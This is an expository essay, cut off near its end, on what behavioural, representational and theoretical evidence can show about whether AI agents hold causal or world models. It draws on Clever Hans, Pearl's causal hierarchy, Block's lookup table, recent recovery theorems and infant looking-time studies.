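# Inferring causal models in AI systems from their behaviour: what evidence is needed

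## What a causal model is and why behaviour may not reveal one

A causal model is an internal structure that lets a system work out what would happen if something in its surroundings were different. Psychologists have long looked for such models in infants, children and animals, and more recently researchers have looked for them in AI systems, including large language models, the neural networks that learn to continue text. Observers have to infer whether a system has a causal model from its answers and choices. This is difficult because a system can often reach the right answer without one, for example through a learned association or a memorised answer. Much of the experimental work consists of ruling out these rival explanations.

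Clever Hans is the best-known case in which a rival explanation proved correct. In Berlin in 1904, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten was showing the public a horse that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, count and keep track of the calendar. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation, and *Clever Hans* reports the tests in detail.

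In one control, the questioner did not know the answer. Von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 right. In a test with numbered cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number on the card, and 8% of the time when nobody present could see it.

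In the other control, Hans wore large blinders for 102 trials to block his view of the questioner. He answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. The remaining 11 were doubtful because Hans strained hard to get a look. He wore the blinders in all 102 trials, so discomfort from them does not explain the failures.

Hans relied on seeing the questioner's head move. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. At the right count the questioner's head jerked upward, and Hans stopped. The jerk was so small that onlookers missed it and the questioner didn't know he was making it. Pfungst then checked this explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. When he stooped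 to write a note without having asked a question, Hans started tapping.

In an ordinary demonstration, "Hans can add" and "Hans stops when the questioner's head goes up" predict the same number of taps, so a thousand more demonstrations would not have helped anyone choose between them. That became possible only when somebody changed the situation so that the two explanations predicted different things. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a similar case in AI. A network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on photographs like those in its training data. Its developers found that it tended to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training data. A regularity like this, which yields right answers without the ability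 being tested, is called a shortcut.

### Three things a system might represent

The phrase "world model" is too broad to be useful without a qualifier. Broadly, it means an internal structure that represents part of the environment and that the system uses. Mitchell collects several definitions from the AI literature. Some require the structure to capture causes, while others require only that it simulate aspects of the outside world. Three narrower claims are worth distinguishing.

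A *state representation* is internal information about the current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. Hans had a simple one, since he tracked the posture of the person in front of him closely enough to react to a jerk of the head in about a third of a second.

A *transition model* is internal information about which state follows from a given state and action. A chess player who can picture the board after a knight moves has one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, usually mean a transition model when they say "world model".

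*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a *structural causal model* as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from its causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. With these parts, one can calculate what would follow from a change that nobody has ever made.

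Mitchell illustrates the difference between these claims with a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, who ranks models of the solar system by the questions they help to answer. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to each other tomorrow. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.

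Evidence that a system represents the state of the world is therefore weak evidence for anything more demanding, such as a causal model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, the state of the world can be decoded from a network's internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, "causally used" and able to support generalisation to new situations. Causally using information is easily confused with having information about causes. Information is causally used if it affects what the system does, and this could be true of information about a chess position, which has no causal content. A network could causally use a great deal of information without having any about causes.

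### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X suggest about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactuals (what would Y have been, had X been different?). A standard example from philosophy, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, shows how questions at different levels can have different answers. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and shortly afterwards brings a storm.

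Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pressure falls on 20 days in 100 and the barometer needle drops on exactly those days. A storm needs low pressure and some further weather conditions, which are present on 80 days in 100 regardless of the pressure. Storms then come on 16 days in 100. This is a complete structural causal model, in which pressure and the further conditions are determined outside the model, the needle depends on pressure alone, and the storm depends on pressure and the further conditions.

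*Seeing.* When the barometer needle has dropped, the chance of a storm is 80%. Anybody who keeps a record of needle readings and storms can find this figure by counting.

Pushing the needle down with a finger is an *intervention*. In the model, this replaces the function that normally sets the needle with a constant, which cuts the needle off from the pressure and leaves everything else unchanged. The chance of a storm is therefore 16%, the same as on any other day. In symbols, P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, while P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.16.

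A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose the barometer needle dropped yesterday and a storm came. Would the storm have come if somebody had held the needle up? We first infer from what happened that the pressure fell and the other conditions for a storm were present. We then replace the needle's function with the constant "up" and run the model again with yesterday's background conditions. The storm is still certain to come. The interventional question is how often a storm would come if somebody held the needle up on a day picked at random, and the answer is only 16% of the time. The answers differ, even though the imagined action is the same, because the counterfactual keeps everything the evidence revealed about yesterday.

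Observational data can mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that doctors give mostly to patients with a certain symptom, who also happen to have a natural resistance to the disease. In the records, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, so the drug looks beneficial. But 25% of all patients would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40% if no one were, so it is actually harmful.

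Experiments close that gap, but they can't always show what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Suppose half the patients in a randomised trial recover with a pill and half recover without it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop every other patient from recovering. The trial data would be the same either way. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one. A related proof about agents shows that several causal models can fit the same behaviour.

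The three claims about a system do not match the three levels exactly. A state representation encodes where things are, which is not enough by itself to answer any question about change. A transition model looks like knowledge of interventions, since it takes an action and returns a result, but whether it is depends on how the system acquired it. If the system learned from records in which nobody ever touched the needle, it may well predict a storm when a child pushes the needle down. Where nothing is hidden or random, as in chess, a good transition model can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, by going back to the earlier position, playing the other move and seeing what follows. A structural causal model becomes necessary when there are hidden conditions and chance, as in the weather example, because the system then has to work out what the background was and hold it fixed.

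This also gives the word "explanatory" a usable meaning. A barometer predicts storms well but doesn't explain them, because moving its needle would not change whether a storm came. Air pressure does explain them, because there would have been no storm had the pressure been high. On the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account, explaining an outcome means being able to say how it would have differed if its causes had differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this account alongside Pearl's. A model explains more when it covers more of these possible changes. The head-jerk explanation of Hans meets Woodward's standard because it gives the number of taps for any moment at which the questioner might choose to look up.

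### What it means to say that a system has a model

Suppose a system correctly answers every question about needles and storms, including questions about interventions and about yesterday. There are two quite different views of what it means to add that the system *has* a causal model.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett held that attributing beliefs to a thing is a strategy for predicting it. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its situation and want given its purposes, and expects it to act accordingly. If this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of circumstances, then on Dennett's view it has those beliefs, and no discovery about its insides could show otherwise. He argued that the patterns this strategy picks out are real, because anyone who ignored them would need a vastly longer description to predict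 the same behaviour.

His example, from an earlier essay, was a chess program that a rival programmer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was true in the sense that it helped people play against the program. But no line of code or stored item had that content. The early queen moves resulted from many other rules working together.

A realist requires more than accurate prediction. Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), took beliefs to be inner states that have content and cause behaviour because of their place in the system. On this view, if there is no such state, the attribution is false however well it predicts. A system with a causal model of the weather must therefore have one internal state that stands for the pressure and another that stands for the barometer needle, and the way these states affect one another must match the way pressure and needle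 are related outside. If an experimenter altered the pressure state, the system's storm forecast should change, but altering the needle state while holding the pressure state fixed should leave the forecast unchanged.

What counts as evidence depends on the reading. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds: behavioural evidence from tests that treat the system as a closed box, representational evidence about what information its internal activity encodes, and mechanistic evidence about whether that information affects what the system does. Behavioural evidence can in principle be enough on Dennett's reading, but on the realist's it can only make an inner model likely, and the rest of the support has to come from the other two kinds. Dennett's side can fairly point out that people routinely attribute causal understanding to one another without examining anyone's brain. The realist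 can give a practical reply: anyone relying on a system wants to know how it will behave in untested conditions, and a matching inner structure is a reason to expect its success to carry over.

On Dennett's reading, Hans still would not count as knowing arithmetic. Attributing arithmetic to the horse predicted his answers only while the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. This way of predicting him failed when he wore blinders, so it was not reliable.

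### The giant look-up table

The strongest argument that behaviour alone can never be enough comes from Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a typed conversation of limited length between a judge and a machine. Only finitely many strings of characters could make up such a conversation. Programmers with unlimited time go through all of them and keep every one in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine stores this list. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next reply from it. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three contributions, and so on to the end.

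The machine will converse sensibly on any subject, but all it does is search a list. The same method could give it a right answer to every question about pressure and storms that fits the time limit, including counterfactual ones. Block concludes that the machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. Two systems could therefore behave identically while only one of them is intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

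An obvious reply is that no such machine could exist, because the table needs an entry for every course the conversation might take. Even if the judge could choose from only 100 remarks at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would need 100^20, or 10^40, entries. Forty turns would need 10^80, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that copes with long, open-ended questioning must therefore use some method other than looking answers up, and that method must be far more compact than the table.

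Block anticipated this objection and replied that his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He is right, and his conclusion holds as a point about concepts, since "behaves as if it had a causal model" does not *mean* "has a causal model". But a full lookup table can be ruled out as an explanation of how an actual system succeeds in an open-ended exchange.

For AI systems, the argument from size has two limits. First, it rules out a lookup table only when the test is large and unpredictable. The answer key to a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each fits into 250 bytes, and a system trained on the questions could easily store all of it. Second, a system can be more compact than the table without containing a causal model. Hans was, and so are collections of rules of thumb that each work in a narrow range, and systems that use what the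 computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk Mitchell gave in 2025, explains this term as working out an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data. A system that does this can answer new questions, which Block's table cannot, but it may still have nothing inside that corresponds to pressure acting on a needle. Approximate retrieval is therefore a much more serious rival to a causal model than the table is, and the argument from size does not rule it out.

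### Performance, competence and Morgan's canon

A system can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish *performance*, what a system does on one occasion, from *competence*, what it can do under suitable conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she did not follow the wording of the question. Mitchell gives an example from AI in which the format of the task hid the models' competence. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that several small language models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities the same models assigned to sentences reflected the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical ones.

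People can use the distinction to excuse any failure. Someone determined to believe in Hans could have said that he knew his sums but the blinders upset him. A control of the kind described above tests this excuse by restoring the cue while keeping the alleged hindrance in place. Hans, still in blinders, answered correctly as soon as he could see the questioner.

Often no such control is available, and the evidence fits both a rich explanation and a simple one. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon: an action should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. One of his examples was his fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate's latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head between the railings at one place after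 another, happened one day to do so under the latch, and over many repetitions dropped the movements that did nothing. An association between a place, a movement and an open gate was enough to explain the behaviour, though a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that Tony understood how a latch holds a gate shut.

Under Morgan's canon, a researcher whose facts fit two explanations should prefer the one that relies on "lower" mental processes. People still disagree about whether "lower" has a clear meaning and whether the preference is justified. Researchers did not need the canon in the case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, because after the tests with blinders and whispered sums only one explanation fitted.

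## Theorems on what an agent's behaviour determines

Pfungst settled the case of Clever Hans by finding conditions in which the rival explanations predicted different answers. An observer who cannot change the conditions may never be able to tell such explanations apart, however long they watch. Since 2024, several researchers have proved theorems about what observation can establish about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Some set limits on what an agent's choices reveal about its causal model. Others show that if an agent does well enough in enough situations, its behaviour reveals a model of its surroundings.

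### Two models behind the same choices

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. A hidden variable U stands for everything else about the patient and takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability.

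The theorems assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for blood pressure and recovery under either treatment, among patients like those it was trained on. They also assume that the system always picks the treatment that is best on average according to its model, and that the observer has an unlimited record of treatments, blood pressures and outcomes.

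Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table gives two structural causal models the system might have, worked out for each value of U. A 1 means the patient recovers.

| U | Z without second drug | No second drug, treatment 0 (A and B) | No second drug, treatment 1 (A and B) | Z fixed at 1: Model A, treatment 0 | Z fixed at 1: Model A, treatment 1 | Z fixed at 1: Model B, treatment 0 | Z fixed at 1: Model B, treatment 1 |
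|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the two models agree about every patient, so no amount of data from the original hospital can distinguish them. With the drug, a system that has Model A will prescribe treatment 1 and one that has Model B will prescribe treatment 0. The disagreement comes entirely from patients with U = 2, 3 or 5. Their blood pressure is normally 0, so nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is 1, and the models can differ about this. Patients with U = 1 or 4 have a blood pressure of 1 even without the drug, so the models must agree about them.

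This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, in which Bareinboim and colleagues showed that data from one of Pearl's levels are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. "Almost never" means that for every structural causal model outside a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting, some other model matches it at the lower level but differs at the higher one. The medical observer has interventional data about the treatments but only observational data about blood pressure, and knowing the effects of setting one variable is not enough to determine the effects of setting another.

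### When an observer can rule a decision out

The patients with U = 1 and 4 limit how much the compatible models can differ. The worst case for treatment 1 is that none of the other patients recover with it and all of them recover with treatment 0. Treatment 1 then succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% + 60% = 80% of the time, a deficit of 0.4. Model B is this case. In the worst case for treatment 0, it succeeds 20% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 100% of the time, a deficit of 0.8. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment is worse.

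In general, the observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some alternative d does better in its own worst case than d\* does in its best case. When the system has no other information about the patient, the condition is

P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d\*(Y = 1, Z = z) + P_d\*(Z ≠ z),

where Y = 1 means recovery, z is the value at which the new drug fixes blood pressure, and the subscript gives the treatment. Whenever the condition fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that fit the record and disagree about whether d\* is best. The last term does most of the work, because it is the share of patients about whom the record is uninformative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, that 80% of all patients both had it and recovered with treatment 1, and that the matching figure for treatment 0 was 60%. Treatment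 1 would then succeed at least 80% of the time and treatment 0 at most 70%, so the observer could be sure of the system's choice. Prediction is safe, in other words, when the new situation was already common in the old data.

Vaguer changes make the system's decisions harder to predict. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer does not know how it will interpret the change, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any decision. Behaviour also reveals little about some counterfactual beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if she would have done equally well under the same decision had she belonged to a different group. When outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, the possible values of the gap between these two outcomes in the system's model always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never show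 that a system regards its decision as unfair in this sense, or as close to fair. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to bound. In the pill trial described earlier, where half the patients recovered in each group, the share who would have been better off without the pill could be anywhere from none to half.

Bellot and colleagues use the structural causal model to represent the system's decisions and make no claim about its architecture. This is close to Dennett's position, which they cite. On the realist view, by contrast, examining the system's internals might reveal whether it has Model A or Model B before any patient on the second drug arrives.

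### Agents that adapt to every change

The observer's uncertainty shrinks if they can also watch the system in environments where somebody has intervened on some of the variables. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study the extreme case, in which an agent makes good decisions under every intervention in a certain broad class, and ask what can be inferred from its decisions. They measure the quality of a decision by its *regret*, the amount by which the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible.

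The method is to mix interventions and find the mixture at which the agent's decision changes. In the barometer example, a forecaster says "storm" or "no storm" and scores a point when it is right. It sees no instruments and knows only how the weather will be manipulated: with probability q, somebody lowers the air pressure, and otherwise somebody prevents the storm outright. Low pressure brings a storm 80% of the time, so the chance of a storm is 0.8q. A perfect forecaster switches to "storm" when this chance passes 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625. An observer who sees only the switch can recover the 80% figure by calculating 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

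The same method shows that the needle doesn't affect whether there is a storm. With probability q, somebody pushes the needle down, and otherwise somebody sets off a storm. The forecaster switches to "no storm" at a q of about 0.595, which implies a 16% chance of a storm when the needle is pushed down. If somebody holds the needle up instead, the forecaster switches at the same q. A forecaster that had only learned to associate low needles with storms would switch at a different q in each case.

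Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an optimal agent's switching points determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's payoff. If the agent has some regret, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well under such interventions.

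The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must do well under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, including variables it can't see, and the observer must know what the agent is trying to maximise. The proof covers only decisions that do not themselves change the environment, such as forecasts and classifications. In the medical example, meeting the conditions would mean watching the system treat patients whose blood pressure somebody had artificially set, which is the behaviour the observer wanted to predict. The recovered model does extend to cases the observer has not watched, such as new goals and more complicated changes to the environment. But the theorem is more useful for showing what adaptability requires than for forecasting what a particular system will do. An agent that could cope with every such change would have to have learned the causal structure,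 by whatever method. Whether any existing system copes that well is an empirical question, and tests of trained models have found many failures.

### Reading a transition model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The "world model" they recover is a transition model that gives each possible next state a probability. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in, and that the transition probabilities stay constant.

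A goal in this framework is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or several such sequences joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

To recover the transition probabilities, an observer gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, suppose the observer wants to know how likely a robot's push is to open a sticky door. The observer asks the robot to flash a green or red light and then push the door ten times, closing it after each opening. The robot succeeds if it flashes green and the door opens at most k times, or if it flashes red and the door opens more than k times. After flashing a light, the robot can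 only push, so its choice of colour indicates which result is more likely.

The observer repeats the offer with different values of k. If a push opens the door 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings in ten is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot flashes red for every k up to six and green from seven onwards. From this switch, the observer can conclude that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The observer does not need to see any pushes, because the estimate uses only the robot's first move.

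A less than perfect robot may switch slightly early or late. With δ = 0.1, it can afford to pick the less likely result only if that result still has a chance of at least 47%, so its mistakes stay close to the correct switching point. Richens and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth n = 11, which allows five pushes, is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At n = 101, which allows fifty pushes, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would also give a bound of about 0.07 if it kept this up to a depth of 1,001.

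This accuracy does not extend to rare events. For a transition with a 1% probability, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible.

At the other extreme, some agents pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, put no bound on any transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action is best for each goal. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, whatever the probability of that effect. So an agent could score perfectly on any number of one-step tasks without having a transition model.

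They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the procedure still worked well on average. At a depth setting of 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

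This result is encouraging for the procedure, since no real agent will meet the theorem's condition on every goal, but it is weaker evidence about agents in general. According to the appendix, each test agent learned an explicit transition model from its exploration and used it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows only that the procedure can recover, from an agent's choices alone, a model that the agent was built to learn. The more surprising claim, that a capable agent built without a model must acquire the same information, depends on the proof.

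### Random choices, average performance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem leaves out agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see everything. Two papers from 2026 address both gaps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the red and green lights will always succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so an agent can have a failure rate of one half without any information about the door. Randomising also makes the estimate less precise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty pushes, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomises.

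*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement on every goal with one on the agent's average regret over a set of test goals. This is much more realistic, because an evaluator can estimate an average from a sample but can't check every case. However, the conclusion then also holds only on average. Part of the error bound shrinks as goals get longer, but another part is proportional to the average regret and remains however long the goals are. An agent with low average regret may therefore know nothing about a few of the transitions.

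Recovery is also harder when the agent can't see the whole state, because several hidden situations may look alike and the agent's choices reflect a mixture of them. Nayebi asks instead what the agent must remember. Suppose a robot faces a closed door, and sometimes it saw somebody lock the door a minute earlier. The door looks the same either way, but the right bet about whether a push will open it differs. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, so it will often lose in one of them. An agent with low enough regret on such pairs of cases must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two cases. This is a rare case in which behaviour supports a conclusion about the agent's internal state, namely that it represents part of the state of its environment, but the result doesn't show how the agent stores that information.

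An agent can bet perfectly without revealing its predictions. At even odds, a robot that gives the door a 60% chance of opening and one that gives it a 90% chance will both bet on "open". Nayebi proves that, in general, an observer can't recover an agent's predictions from such bets, but can do so by asking it to choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds. If the agent makes no errors, its choices across ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning determine each probability to within 0.05.

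### Information in the policy and models in the agent

All the recovery results concern the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action for each history and goal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Anyone who had the whole policy could calculate the transition probabilities, but the agent itself may not represent them internally.

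Block's look-up table illustrates the gap. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the observer queries each one with fifty values of k, the answers are 100,000 first moves, each a choice between two actions, and they would fit into 12.5 kilobytes. A machine that stored these moves and a short list of directions for getting from any state to any other could pass every query by looking up the answer. The theorem implies that the table contains an accurate transition model, but the table does not contain one by Fodor's standard, because no single entry stands for the stickiness of the door and changing one entry would alter only one answer.

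The argument that a lookup table would be too large would rule one out only if the agent were competent at all goals of depth n. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. The agent's behaviour on a small, well-chosen set of goals is therefore enough to work out the transition probabilities, but not to show that the agent did more than look up its answers.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) sets aside the agent's structure and measures only information. Learning which policy is optimal for one particular reward gives n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities with any precision. An agent's policy must fit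 its environment in some respects to pursue one goal well, but this fit falls far short of a full model of the environment.

As Richens and colleagues rightly object, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is far weaker than the title of their paper, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The proof shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, without randomising. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as a model, but it could assign the same action to every state. If constant heating were the best policy for a house, for example, a heater wired permanently on would count as a model of the house. This shows why the newer theorems need goals with many steps or tests with varied answers. Nayebi has to exclude tests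 on which one answer is almost always right, because an agent could pass them by always giving that answer.

Theorems in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage have a related weakness. They show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves *as if* it were maximising a payoff given some set of beliefs. As Richens and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish whether the beliefs are true, and one may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their own procedure recovers the actual transition probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the actual environment. If one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether true or false, but the model's existence is then assumed rather than proved.

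Richens and colleagues warn of similar circular reasoning in research on the insides of neural networks. A researcher may alter what seems to be a network's representation of the world and check that the network's behaviour changes as if the world itself had changed. They argue that requiring this consistency amounts to assuming that the agent already responds well to interventions, which by the 2024 theorem amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes the consistency, but much less to a researcher who measures it and could have found it absent.

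The theorems themselves could be called circular. If a robot always correctly picks the likelier of "more than k" and "at most k", for every k, its choices already more or less give the probability. Assuming competence therefore assumes most of the conclusion, and the hard part of applying the theorems is establishing that competence. This is not a flaw in the proofs, and it is informative that ordinary-looking goals about pushing doors and returning to them can contain questions of this kind.

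### Finitely many tests, and questions about what would have happened

No observer can establish by testing that an agent is competent over all goals. The proof of the 2025 theorem needs only n goals for each transition, so in a small environment an observer could test the agent on all of them and compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones. This check is not feasible in an environment the size of a city, or in one whose true probabilities nobody knows, so the observer has to extrapolate from the goals they tried. The theorems do not justify this extrapolation. They assume that the agent is competent over the specified set of goals, and a finite record of success is inductive evidence for that assumption.

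If we assume less about an agent's competence, we can infer less about its world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a version for agents that are competent only with a limited set of intended outcomes and the actions suited to bringing them about. An observer can recover a partial model from such an agent, covering only those actions. Nayebi makes the same point about internal distinctions: no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test. A delivery robot that handles every door in a building may have no information about what happens when it pushes a window.

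The model recovered from an agent's behaviour is also limited to transition probabilities. Suppose each state of the weather environment includes the air pressure and the needle's position. The transition model gives the probability of tomorrow's pressure and needle position after each of the agent's actions. It does not generally show whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, because almost any set of transition probabilities fits both. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. An agent could achieve any goal it was given, using the actions it has, and still be unable to predict what would happen if somebody else moved the needle.

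Nayebi shows that if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities are enough to answer questions about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. They are generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a given occasion. Suppose the sticky door opens half the time when the robot pushes and half the time when it pulls. If the robot has just pushed and the door opened, we can't tell from these probabilities whether a pull would have opened it too, which is the same difficulty as in the pill trial. Even if the agent had all the probabilities exactly right and an observer recovered them perfectly, neither would have a basis for an answer. In an environment without chance, such as chess, the probabilities are enough to answer counterfactual questions too.

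## Looking-time experiments on object permanence in infants

The theorems recover a model from an agent's choices among many goals. A five-month-old baby can't be tested this way because she can barely coordinate her hands, so psychologists have mostly measured how long babies look at things. Their best-known experiments are about *object permanence*, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. These experiments test whether a baby has a state representation, in this case information about where a hidden object is now.

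### Piaget's search test and the A-not-B error

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth while a baby watched. Until about nine months, babies did not try to lift the cloth, although they could grasp both cloths and toys. Piaget concluded that for a young infant, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight.

Babies who have begun to search for hidden objects make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B, which is just as close, while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A. Most babies stop doing this at around twelve months. Piaget thought that younger babies still connected the toy with the action that had uncovered it before.

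Later experiments made that interpretation doubtful. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that making babies wait less than two seconds before reaching was enough to cause the error at seven and a half months, but at twelve months it took more than ten seconds. Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 that babies also make the error when there is no hidden toy and the experimenter only draws attention to one lid and then the other. Reaching habits and memory lapses may therefore account for much of the error.

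Babies may also fail to lift the cloth because they cannot yet combine actions. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, point out that the baby has to lift the cloth solely so that she can then reach for the toy. Babies start to combine actions like this at about nine months, whatever the task. A younger baby might know that the toy is under the cloth but be unable to retrieve it, which would make her failure one of performance rather than competence.

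### The rotating screen

Baillargeon and colleagues therefore designed a test in which babies only had to look. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor of a small stage, swung up and away from the baby like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. The experimenters repeated this until the baby lost interest, a procedure called *habituation*. Each trial ended when the baby looked away for two seconds, and the trials stopped once her looking time over three in a row had fallen to half its level in the first three. This took about seven trials on average.

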